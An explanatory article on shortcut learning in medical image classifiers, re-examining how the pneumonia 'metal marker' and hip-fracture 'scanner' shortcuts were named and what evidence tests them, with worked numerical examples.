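# Medical imaging shortcuts in which the named artifact was only part of the cue

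## How a shortcut gets a name, and what it takes to test the name

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph of a patient and returns a score for the presence of a disease. Researchers have built classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays, for hip fractures and for skin cancer, and many do well on the images their developers set aside for testing. Some of that success comes from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. When researchers find a shortcut, they usually report it as a single visible object, such as the metal marker in pneumonia detection or the chest drain in the detection of collapsed lungs. These reports are often right that the object matters, but testing whether it is the whole shortcut takes a different kind of evidence.

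### Training on labelled scans

To build a classifier, developers gather thousands of images and label each one, for example as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The labels often come from software that searches radiologists' reports. The developers then split the images into three sets, as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes. The program learns from the training set, the developers choose its settings using the tuning set, and they hold back the test set to estimate how well the program will do on new patients.

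The program is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide it into two parts. A "backbone" turns the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, the features. A prediction layer then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are no better than guesses. During training, a procedure compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, repeating this many thousands of times.

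The network gets an image and a label, with no account of why the label is correct, so it can learn any pattern that lowers the error, even one outside the lungs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives two reasons why training often settles on the wrong pattern: the shortcut may be easier to learn, or the real signs may be noisier. For example, a letter that a machine prints on the film looks the same each time, while a faint haze in a lung looks different in every patient. Still, a model may not use a shortcut that is present in the data. The cue is everything in the image that a model uses for a prediction, whether or not anyone has named it.

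The usual measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. An internal test uses new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses images from hospitals that supplied none. A shortcut that depends on one hospital's practices keeps working in the internal test but tends to fail in the external one, so a large drop in AUC from internal to external is a warning sign.

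### Why hospitals produce shortcuts

Hospitals do not image everyone in the same way. Patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and they are more likely to be seriously ill. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the case of an X-ray machine that stays in a ward for COVID-19 patients. If the machine leaves any recognisable trace in its images, that trace predicts COVID-19. Treatment can also be visible in an image, as tubes and wires. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples, including the notes and measuring marks that clinicians leave on images and the blur in brain scans of patients whose tremor stops them from lying still.

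Developers also pool scans from several sites, which can create a shortcut that no single hospital's data contained. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospital A supplies 1,000 scans of which 400 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000 of which 20 do. A program that gives every scan from A the score 0.4 and every scan from B the score 0.02 uses no information about the lungs, yet its AUC on the pooled set is about 0.79 (counting ties as half). The hospital is a confounder, a variable associated with both the image and the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes the extreme version, in which all the positive cases come from one source and all the negative cases from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Many of these are acquisition differences,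 which come from the scanner, its settings, the patient's position, or the processing and storage of the file.

Pooling creates a correlation that exists only in the dataset, but the link between portable machines and severe illness exists in hospitals generally, so an external test may not expose a model that relies on it. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could work well at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use. Its predictions would reflect information doctors already had when they ordered the scan.

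### From a heatmap to a name

The search for a shortcut often starts with a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a model's output. One common kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map shows a location, and the viewer has to decide what mattered there. A hot spot over a printed letter could reflect the letter's shape, its brightness, or its distance from the edge of the film. In practice, the viewer sees a letter and first explains the result by saying that the model reads the letter. The letter becomes the named artifact, the single visible object or property that people say the model relies on.

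This way of working favours objects with an outline and an everyday name over differences in contrast or file compression, which cover the whole image. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, note that looking for patterns in a model's errors depends heavily on what the auditor can recognise by eye, and that labelling suspected subgroups by hand depends on what the researcher already knows. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) warns of cues that are not obvious to people at all.

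### Readable, used, complete

"The model relies on the marker" can mean three things of increasing strength, and writers often run them together.

An artifact is *readable* if the image contains enough information to recover it, or to recover the variable behind it, such as the hospital. Researchers can check this by training a classifier to predict the hospital instead of the disease. Success shows only that the images contain this information. Glocker and colleagues stress that even the features of a disease model may contain it while the prediction layer does not use it. In their example with coloured shapes, a network may need the same two features to tell blue from orange and crosses from circles, but it weights them differently for each task, and knowing the colour does not help predict the shape.

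A model *uses* an artifact if its output changes when only the artifact changes. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) approach this by subtracting a characteristic from a network's features and measuring how far the AUC for each finding falls. They call the result an association because the subtraction may also remove other image features that correlate with the characteristic.

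An artifact is a *complete* explanation if the model uses nothing else, except perhaps signs of the disease. If the score drops after someone removes a marker, that is good evidence that the model used the marker but very poor evidence that the marker is a complete explanation, because the drop doesn't show what produced the rest of the score. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) acknowledges that real shortcuts may combine several confounders in ways that analyzing one factor at a time does not capture.

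### Changing the images or the test set

To show more than that a cue is "readable", researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the image or the make-up of the test set to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The intervention must separate cues that always occurred together in training. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) explains that if several cues predict the label equally well, only test images in which the cues disagree can show which one a model follows.

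Masking means covering part of the image, usually with a black or grey patch, and comparing the model's scores before and after. Researchers can cover the suspected artifact, or they can cover the lungs to test how well the model performs with no disease visible. The training data may not have included such patches, so the patch itself may cause part of any change in score. Swapping a marker for one from another image is less disruptive. DeGrave and colleagues compare these swaps with swaps of random patches of the same size, which shows how much an arbitrary edit changes the score.

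Researchers can build a matched test set without altering the images. They select cases so that the patients with and without the disease have the same mix of hospitals, scanners or ages, and a model that relied on differences in that mix loses its advantage. Researchers can match only on recorded variables, and a drop in performance does not show which property of the scanner, for example, had helped the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that scanner and hospital also correlate with the severity and visibility of the disease, so matching can change how hard the cases are.

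A counterfactual image is a generated version of a real image in which a chosen property, or the model's prediction, is different. For example, a second network may redraw a negative radiograph until it resembles a positive one, and researchers then look at what changed. The main advantage is that nobody has to guess the cue in advance. But the changes only show what could separate the two groups, so researchers still have to run the classifier on the edited images to test whether it relies on those differences. These edits work better for a local object, such as a medical device, than for scanner type, whose effects aren't confined to one part of the image.

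### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical classifier for a lung disease is trained on images from two hospitals. The positive images come from a hospital that prints its laterality marker (the letter showing the patient's left or right side) in one typeface and leaves a dark border around the film. The negative images come from a hospital that uses another typeface and leaves no border. On test images from the same hospitals, the classifier gives positives an average score of 0.9 and negatives 0.1. Researchers then edit the positive images to match the negative ones, first in the marker alone and then in both the marker and the border.

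| Positive images | Average score | Distance above the negatives | Share of the original gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.8 | none |
| Marker swapped | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Marker swapped and border changed | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.5% |

If the researchers had stopped after testing the marker, they could have correctly reported that the model uses it, but they would have explained only a quarter of the gap. The border accounts for another 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 may come from the disease, a cue nobody has thought of, or both.

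These shares depend on the order of the edits and on the scale used. The figure for the border is its effect after the marker has been removed, and changing the border first could give a different one. The prediction layer computes a total, the log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converts it into the score *p*. For a single image with the scores in the table, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.85 when the marker is removed and to −0.41 when the border is changed as well, compared with −2.20 for a negative image. On this scale the marker accounts for 31% of the distance to the negative image and the border for 29%, whereas on the score scale the border's effect was 1.5 times the marker's. The AUC might not change at all, because it depends only on ranking. If every edited positive still scores above every negative, it remains 1.0 throughout.

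### When either cue is enough

Now suppose that either cue alone is enough for the same classifier. Swapping the marker leaves the positives' average score at 0.9, because the border is still there. Changing only the border also leaves it at 0.9. The average falls to 0.4 only when the researchers change both. Anyone who tested the cues one at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither.

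Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show the trap in a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, and its output is their sum, capped at 1:

*y* = min(1, *i*₁ + *i*₂)

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Small changes to the inputs also have no effect while their sum is above 1, so a saliency map based on small changes gives both inputs a value of zero. Both this saliency map and masking one input at a time miss the model's dependence on the inputs, so their agreement is not evidence that the model ignores them.

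Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller advises intervening on combinations of causes, and adding a cue where it is missing as well as removing it where it is present. In the invented example, researchers would put the positive hospital's marker on a negative image. That image has no telltale border to make the marker unnecessary, so a jump from 0.1 would show that the model uses the marker after all. Testing combinations takes more work, since ten suspected cues give 1,023 of them, and it still leaves out any cue that nobody suspected.

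It is uncertain how often this trap occurs in practice. Mueller, writing about components inside networks rather than objects in images, expects that several causes of one effect will generally add up, each having its own measurable effect. If image cues behave the same way, most tests of a single cue will detect an effect, as the marker swap did in the table. A null result from testing the marker alone supports only the claim that the model can do without the marker when the rest of the image stays the same, not that the model ignores it.

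## Pneumonia detection and the metal marker

In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that metal markers on chest X-rays helped a network recognise which hospital an image came from. These are laterality markers, small tokens that technicians place in a corner of the field of view, and they differ between hospitals. The network could also recognise the hospital from most other parts of the image, and the study's main experiments changed the mix of patients, not the marker. Many accounts of shortcuts in medical imaging begin with a version of this study in which the network diagnosed pneumonia by finding the marker.

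### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

| Hospital system | Radiographs | Patients | Average age | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
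| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

The gap is partly due to differences between the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. It is also partly due to labelling. The software that processed Mount Sinai's reports labelled a scan positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A network that recognises Mount Sinai scans therefore gains information about the labelling rule as well as the patients.

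Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, and shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
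|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

People usually quote the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the bottom row, which the rest of the row helps explain. When tested on images from one hospital at a time, the jointly trained network did about as well as the networks trained on that hospital alone. It had a large advantage only when the test set mixed images from both hospitals.

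After outside reviewers commented on the analysis, the researchers added a comparison with a rule that ignores the image and gives every patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. The rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two datasets but only 20% of the negatives. With those shares, and counting ties as half, the AUC should be about (1 + 0.91 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86.

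By the same totals, the positive image comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH in about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares. Given its results within each hospital, the joint network must have ranked roughly 98% or more of these cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.931, compared with about 90% for the network trained only at Mount Sinai. Training on both hospitals improved the separation between them but barely changed the ranking within each, as expected if the network had learned to use the hospital as a cue.

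This also changes how to interpret the Indiana result. The joint network's AUC of 0.815 there was lower than 0.931, but higher than it achieved at either of its own training hospitals, and higher than either single-hospital network achieved at Indiana. Recognising the hospital system can't help to rank patients who all come from the same one. Much of the drop may therefore come from no longer comparing patients across hospital systems, rather than from worse reading of lungs. The Indiana estimate is imprecise because it includes only 39 pneumonia cases (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

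### Changing the prevalence

To test the effect of the hospital more directly, the researchers built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients with the same mix and on the Indiana data. The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), lists the results. The second column below adds the AUC from predicting pneumonia by hospital alone, calculated from the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals.

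| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, internal and external AUCs were almost equal. As it became more predictive, the internal AUC rose but the external AUC did not. This is the study's best evidence that networks trained to diagnose pneumonia used cues to the hospital, because the sampling changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia without altering the images. The result does not identify which cues the networks used, since a metal token, a difference in contrast and a trace of file compression would all become more useful in the same cohorts.

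The apparent decline at Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, is less certain. The confidence intervals for those two values overlap, and the reported significance tests compare each network's internal and external results, not one cohort with another. The most extreme cohorts also contained only about ten pneumonia cases from one of the hospitals. Networks trained on them learned what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from the other hospital, which could lower their performance elsewhere even without a shortcut. Sampling changed the kind of cases as well as the prevalence. This may be why the internal gain was larger when most of the cases came from Mount Sinai, although knowing the hospital is equally informative whichever one supplies most of the cases.

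The effect also occurs at other hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict nine labels, using four public chest X-ray datasets singly and in pairs. They divided each test set into diseased and healthy patients from each hospital and recorded accuracy in the worst of the four groups. Adding a second hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test also included patients from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for the patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others, which is hard to explain by better detection of the disease. Equalizing disease rates between the hospitals improved 45 of the 47 pooled networks, but only 33 of them then beat the network trained on one hospital.

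### Recognising the hospital

The evidence about the metal marker comes from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system instead of the disease. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). To find out which parts of an image indicated the hospital system, the researchers calculated activation maps, a type of saliency map, for 100 NIH radiographs.

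Near its end, DenseNet-121 reduces the radiograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, or subregions, each holding a list of feature values. The network normally averages each feature over the 49 cells before the last layers convert the averages into a total for each hospital. For the map, the researchers skipped the averaging and calculated a separate total for each cell:

*Y*(cell, hospital) = *b*(hospital) + Σₖ *w*ₖ(hospital) × *x*ₖ(cell)

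Here *x*ₖ is the value of feature *k* in the cell, *w*ₖ is the weight of that feature for the hospital, and *b* is a constant. The three totals for a cell then become probabilities. Writing *Y*ₙ, *Y*ₘ and *Y*ᵢ for NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana:

*P*(NIH) = exp(*Y*ₙ) / [exp(*Y*ₙ) + exp(*Y*ₘ) + exp(*Y*ᵢ)]

The researchers counted a cell as decisive if this probability was at least 95%. If the other two totals are equal, the NIH total has to exceed each of them by about 3.6 to reach that threshold. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells (73%) were decisive, and the count ranged from 21 to 49 across the 100 images. A marker in one corner would normally cover only one or two cells.

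The corners did make especially strong contributions, and the researchers call laterality labels "particularly influential". But most cells pointed to the correct hospital, so an ordinary map would have been bright nearly everywhere. To show the marker's contribution, they used another formula, *Y*ₙ − *Y*ₘ − *Y*ᵢ, and then subtracted its average over all the cells in the image. The subtraction removes whatever the cells have in common, and with it most of the evidence other than the marker. The resulting pictures show a hot spot over the metal token but, according to the caption, leave out many regions that also contributed.

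According to the study, the metal tokens made it trivial to identify the site, but the networks "did not require this indicator", since most subregions of an image contained signs of its origin. The researchers suggest that these signs could come from differences in acquisition protocol, image processing or compression.

### What a subregion contains

The claim that most subregions could identify the hospital "individually" doesn't prove that the network would have recognised the hospital without the marker. Each subregion, or cell, corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its feature values also depend on pixels outside that square. Every convolution, the basic operation in these networks, combines a position with its neighbours, so information spreads over many layers. A cell in the middle of the chest may draw on much of the image, including a bright marker in the corner. The average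 of 35.7 cells is therefore not a count of independent clues. Zech gives a milder form of this warning in a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, noting that the hot areas on such maps may be wider than the object responsible.

Cropping the image before it reaches the network avoids the problem. Compton and colleagues trained networks to recognise which of four datasets an image came from, using only a square from the image's centre. The datasets were equally represented, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

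| Side of central square, in pixels | Accuracy among four datasets |
|---|---|
| 128 | 99.4% |
| 64 | 97.4% |
| 32 | 90.4% |
| 16 | 79.6% |
| 8 | 73.0% |

Networks trained on crops of 8 by 8 pixels distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. Each crop covered about 0.1% of a 224-by-224 image and contained no corner marker. This is much firmer evidence than the activation maps that a radiograph's origin can be identified without the marker. But these were new networks, and only the NIH images overlap with the 2018 study. The earlier hospital network may still have relied heavily on markers because they were there.

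### Wards and the emergency department

Zech and colleagues found a similar problem inside Mount Sinai. They trained a network to distinguish portable radiographs taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it classified all 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could help a network predict the diagnosis even if all its images came from one hospital.

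The researchers later found the reason by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with an inverted greyscale, so air appeared white. These images also carried distinctive printed text that gave the side of the body and showed that the scanner was portable.

The printed text, the inverted greyscale and any other differences between the two makers' machines occurred together, so the perfect score does not show how much each contributed. A heatmap would have made the text the obvious cue to name, even though the inverted greyscale affects the whole picture. The researchers did not separate the cues by reversing the inversion or erasing the text. They also did not test whether a pneumonia network used the department, although the different rates would have made it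 useful for prediction. Scanner and patient group are also linked in hip fracture prediction.

### Did the pneumonia networks use the marker?

The pictures of the metal token come from a network trained only to recognise hospitals. For networks that predict disease, there is less evidence about markers, and most of it comes from Zech's blog post, which shows heatmaps for a few NIH radiographs. These maps compare the disease probability calculated from each cell with the average rate of the disease.

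For one radiograph with signs of pneumonia in the right lung, the network predicted a probability of 5%, which was higher than for 97.5% of the dataset. The lower edges of the image raised the score most, while two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. In another radiograph, the edges, the printed word "PORTABLE" and the laterality markers raised the score, while the abnormal area in the lung lowered it. The network did better on enlarged hearts, where the heart itself contributed strongly, but the area around the marker still raised the score on a portable image and lowered it on a regular one.

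Zech thinks the network had learned to recognise portable scans. The marker would then be one of several signs of the portable machine, along with the printed label and the framing of the image. This is plausible, but Zech could not check it because the NIH dataset doesn't record which images are portable. The examples are also few, and the maps are blurred in the same way as those from the hospital network.

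*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to set how much weight each patch gets. On one chest X-ray with text in the top left corner, a single head put 0.346 of its total weight on the patch with the text, 68 times an equal share. The same head favoured the corners over the lungs in 123 of 200 images. High contrast within the corner predicted this behaviour, but brightness did not. These results are consistent with networks picking out printed annotations, but a large attention weight shows only that the head passed on information from the patch, not that the diagnosis would change without it.

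The evidence is better for a cue that covers the whole image. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained so that its output would not depend on the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. This classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. Because the method changes the training, the improvement is some evidence that using the view had made the standard classifier perform worse there. The view, too, is only part of the cue, since portable machines usually take the front-to-back view, and training a network to ignore the view may also suppress other traces of those machines.

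The direct test would be to swap the NIH token for a Mount Sinai one and measure the change in the jointly trained network's pneumonia score. Zech and colleagues did not swap or cover the token, so we don't know how much it contributed to the 0.931.

### How the hospital became a token

Early coverage of the study focused on hospitals. Imaging Technology News (2018) reported that the networks had "cheated" by using the prevalence of pneumonia at the institution where they had trained. The metal token became prominent with an influential 2020 overview by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* reported that the pneumonia model had learned to tell hospitals apart almost without error, "e.g. by detecting a hospital-specific metal token", and had combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

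The "e.g." keeps the token as an example, but the sentence merges two networks, one trained to recognise hospitals, which did so with near-perfect accuracy, and another that diagnosed pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues add that the model did not learn much about pneumonia, which is hard to reconcile with AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 inside single hospitals, where knowing the hospital is no help. Their opening figure is blunter than their text. Its entry for pneumonia, as reproduced in Palepu and Beam's slides for *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, reads "Looks at hospital token, not lung".

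Later accounts follow the original study's figure more closely than its text. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021), Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues write that the system had learned to identify metal tokens. They call the tokens obvious in hindsight and contrast them with subtler cues such as texture and high-frequency patterns. But the original study proposed that subtle differences across the image explained why the token was unnecessary. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) presents sample radiographs, with red arrows pointing to hospital tokens, as typical examples of shortcut learning.

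The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states that pneumonia networks rely on the metal tokens "instead of learning the pathological features of the disease". It cites a 2023 paper on retraining networks for this claim, not the 2018 study. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers rather than lung pathology.

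These accounts are right that the networks used something other than disease. But they go beyond the evidence when they name the token as the cue rather than the hospital, and when they say the network used the token *instead of* the lungs. Other papers describe the cue more broadly. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* refers to hospital-level and patient-level confounders. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, starts with differences in image appearance and disease rates between institutions and care settings, and mentions the side marker in that context.

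The experiments with central squares suggest that the network could still tell the hospitals apart if the corners of every radiograph were cropped. Describing the token as the whole problem could therefore mislead a developer into thinking that cropping is enough.

### Planting a marker on purpose

In the paper that accompanied those slides, Palepu and Beam (2022) name a different object again, citing Geirhos and colleagues for a pneumonia model that relied on "watermarks" showing the hospital. Their own experiment is still useful here because they control the marker completely.

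They chose five chest findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and gave each its own symbol. They then stamped symbols on radiographs in a training set. Each image had an 81% chance of receiving the symbols for the findings the patient had and a 9% chance of receiving the symbols for the findings the patient did not have. Otherwise it received none. They tested each network on 234 radiographs that three radiologists had labelled by consensus, using the unmarked images, copies with the symbol on the positive images, and copies with the symbol on the negative images. The table gives the AUC averaged over the five findings. "Retraining" means further training on unmarked images amounting to 1% of the CheXpert training data.

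| Network | No symbols | Symbol on positives | Symbol on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Standard, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Standard, trained with symbols, after retraining | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-and-text, trained with symbols, after retraining | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The standard network trained with symbols followed them almost without exception. Its AUC of 0.001 means that nearly every healthy patient with the symbol scored above nearly every sick patient without it. Yet on unmarked images, the same network did as well as one trained without symbols. It had learned to recognise the findings, but the symbol overrode them when present.

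The measured importance of the symbol also depends on how the images are edited. Removing it from the positive images lowers the AUC from 1.000 to 0.872, while moving it to the negative images lowers the AUC to 0.001. Someone who only erased the symbol would seriously underestimate how much the network relies on it.

Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols predicted the findings more strongly than markers would in a typical dataset. The symbols also appeared without the other differences that can naturally accompany a marker, such as a different greyscale or image border. The experiment therefore shows how heavily a network can depend on a marker, but not how heavily the 2018 networks did.

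The experiment's main aim was to compare training methods. The image-and-text network first learned to match each radiograph with its written report, then learned to classify. Palepu and Beam argue that this weakens the shortcut because the network has to match a detailed text and not just a yes-or-no label. After retraining, the image-and-text network still ranked most pairs correctly when the symbols indicated the wrong label, with an AUC of 0.648 against 0.012 for the standard network. Its resistance was only partial, and among networks that had never seen symbols, the image-and-text version did worse on unmarked images after retraining, with an AUC of 0.812 against 0.867 for the standard one.

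## Hip fracture detection and the scanner

A study of hip fractures at Mount Sinai, led by some of the same researchers, again found a link between scanner and patient group. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a classifier that did moderately well on ordinary test images but no better than chance once the patients with and without fractures were alike in other respects. This result doesn't show how much the scanner mattered, because the researchers balanced it together with many other variables. The scanner is still the obvious name for the cue, since it could be identified almost perfectly from the images.

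### Twenty predictions from one radiograph

The researchers collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 devices from four manufacturers. Software that read the radiologists' notes labelled 779 of the radiographs (3%) as fractures. The hospital's records also supplied five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 "hospital process" variables, including the scanner, department, technician, date, radiation dose and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

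The researchers shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through Inception-v3, a network already trained on everyday photographs. The network, whose weights they left unchanged, turned each radiograph into 2,048 features. They compressed these into ten principal components, the combinations of features that varied most across the radiographs, and used logistic regression to predict each variable from those ten numbers. They trained these models on 17,587 radiographs and tested them on 5,970.

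All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. A perfect score was easier to reach because the researchers reduced every variable to two values. For the scanner model, they kept only the two most common devices, so the classifier had to distinguish between two scanners rather than identify one of 12.

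The result for order priority is stranger because priority is an entry in a record. It has no shape or position in the image, so a heatmap could not have outlined it. The classifier must have inferred it from other things, perhaps the patient's condition or the machine.

The scanner was also the main source of variation among the radiographs. It explained 59% of the variance in the first principal component and was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. Principal components keep whatever varies most, whether or not it helps with the diagnosis. A thin fracture line changes few pixels and could easily have been lost in the compression, whereas the scanner's effect on the whole image survived.

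### Predicting fractures without the image

Fifteen of the 19 patient and process variables were significantly associated with fracture, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner. Badgeley and colleagues trained more models, with and without the image features, to see how much these variables could predict by themselves. They used only variables available to the hospital at the time of the X-ray.

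| Information given to the model | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Process variables | 0.89 |
| Patient traits and process variables | 0.87 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.91 |

Process variables predicted fractures better than the image did, and adding the image to them did not improve the prediction (*p* = 0.97). This is probably because the variables reflect what doctors already suspected. A doctor who thinks a hip is broken may order an urgent X-ray and send the patient to a particular department, which has its own machine. Their score of 0.89 therefore measures how well hospital routine predicts the diagnosis, and a model could use any trace of that routine in the image as a shortcut.

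Differences of a few hundredths in this table should be interpreted cautiously, because adding patient traits to the process variables lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.87.

### How matching breaks the link

These comparisons show that a shortcut was available, not that the image classifier took it. To test that, the researchers built matched test sets.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 80 of 100 fracture patients had their X-rays on scanner A and 20 on scanner B, whereas only 30% of the patients without fractures used scanner A. A classifier that gives a high score to every image from A and a low score to every image from B has an AUC of 0.75:

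0.8 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.75

The first term is the chance that the fracture image comes from A and the other image from B. The rest counts half of the ties, in which both come from the same scanner. Now the researchers keep all 100 fracture patients but choose just 100 of the others, 80 from A and 20 from B. The classifier gives each image the same score as before, but its AUC falls to exactly 0.5:

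0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.5

A classifier that recognised broken bones would keep its advantage.

Exact matches are rare when there are many variables. Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's method to measure how much each fracture image differed from each non-fracture image. In its standard form, the method scores a category, such as the scanner, as 0 if the two images match and 1 if they differ. For a number, such as age, the score is the difference divided by the range of that number in the data. The method then averages the scores over all the variables. For each fracture, the researchers picked the most similar non-fracture image that they had not already used. A matched pair could still come from different scanners if the two patients were alike in most other ways.

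### From 0.77 to 0.52

The researchers built four smaller test sets, each with the same 207 fracture images and about as many images without fractures. They chose the images without fractures at random for one set and by increasingly strict matching for the other three. The preprint of the same title (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) also reports error counts, which the last column gives as percentages.

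| How the images without fractures were chosen | AUC | Fractures flagged | Images without fractures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so it is indistinguishable from chance.

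The AUC fell because the classifier's false alarms nearly tripled, while it flagged about three quarters of the fractures throughout, at nearly the same threshold. It gave similar scores to X-rays of fracture patients and X-rays of people without fractures whose records resembled those of the fracture patients. Matching on age and sex alone, which is all that many public datasets would allow, would not have revealed the problem.

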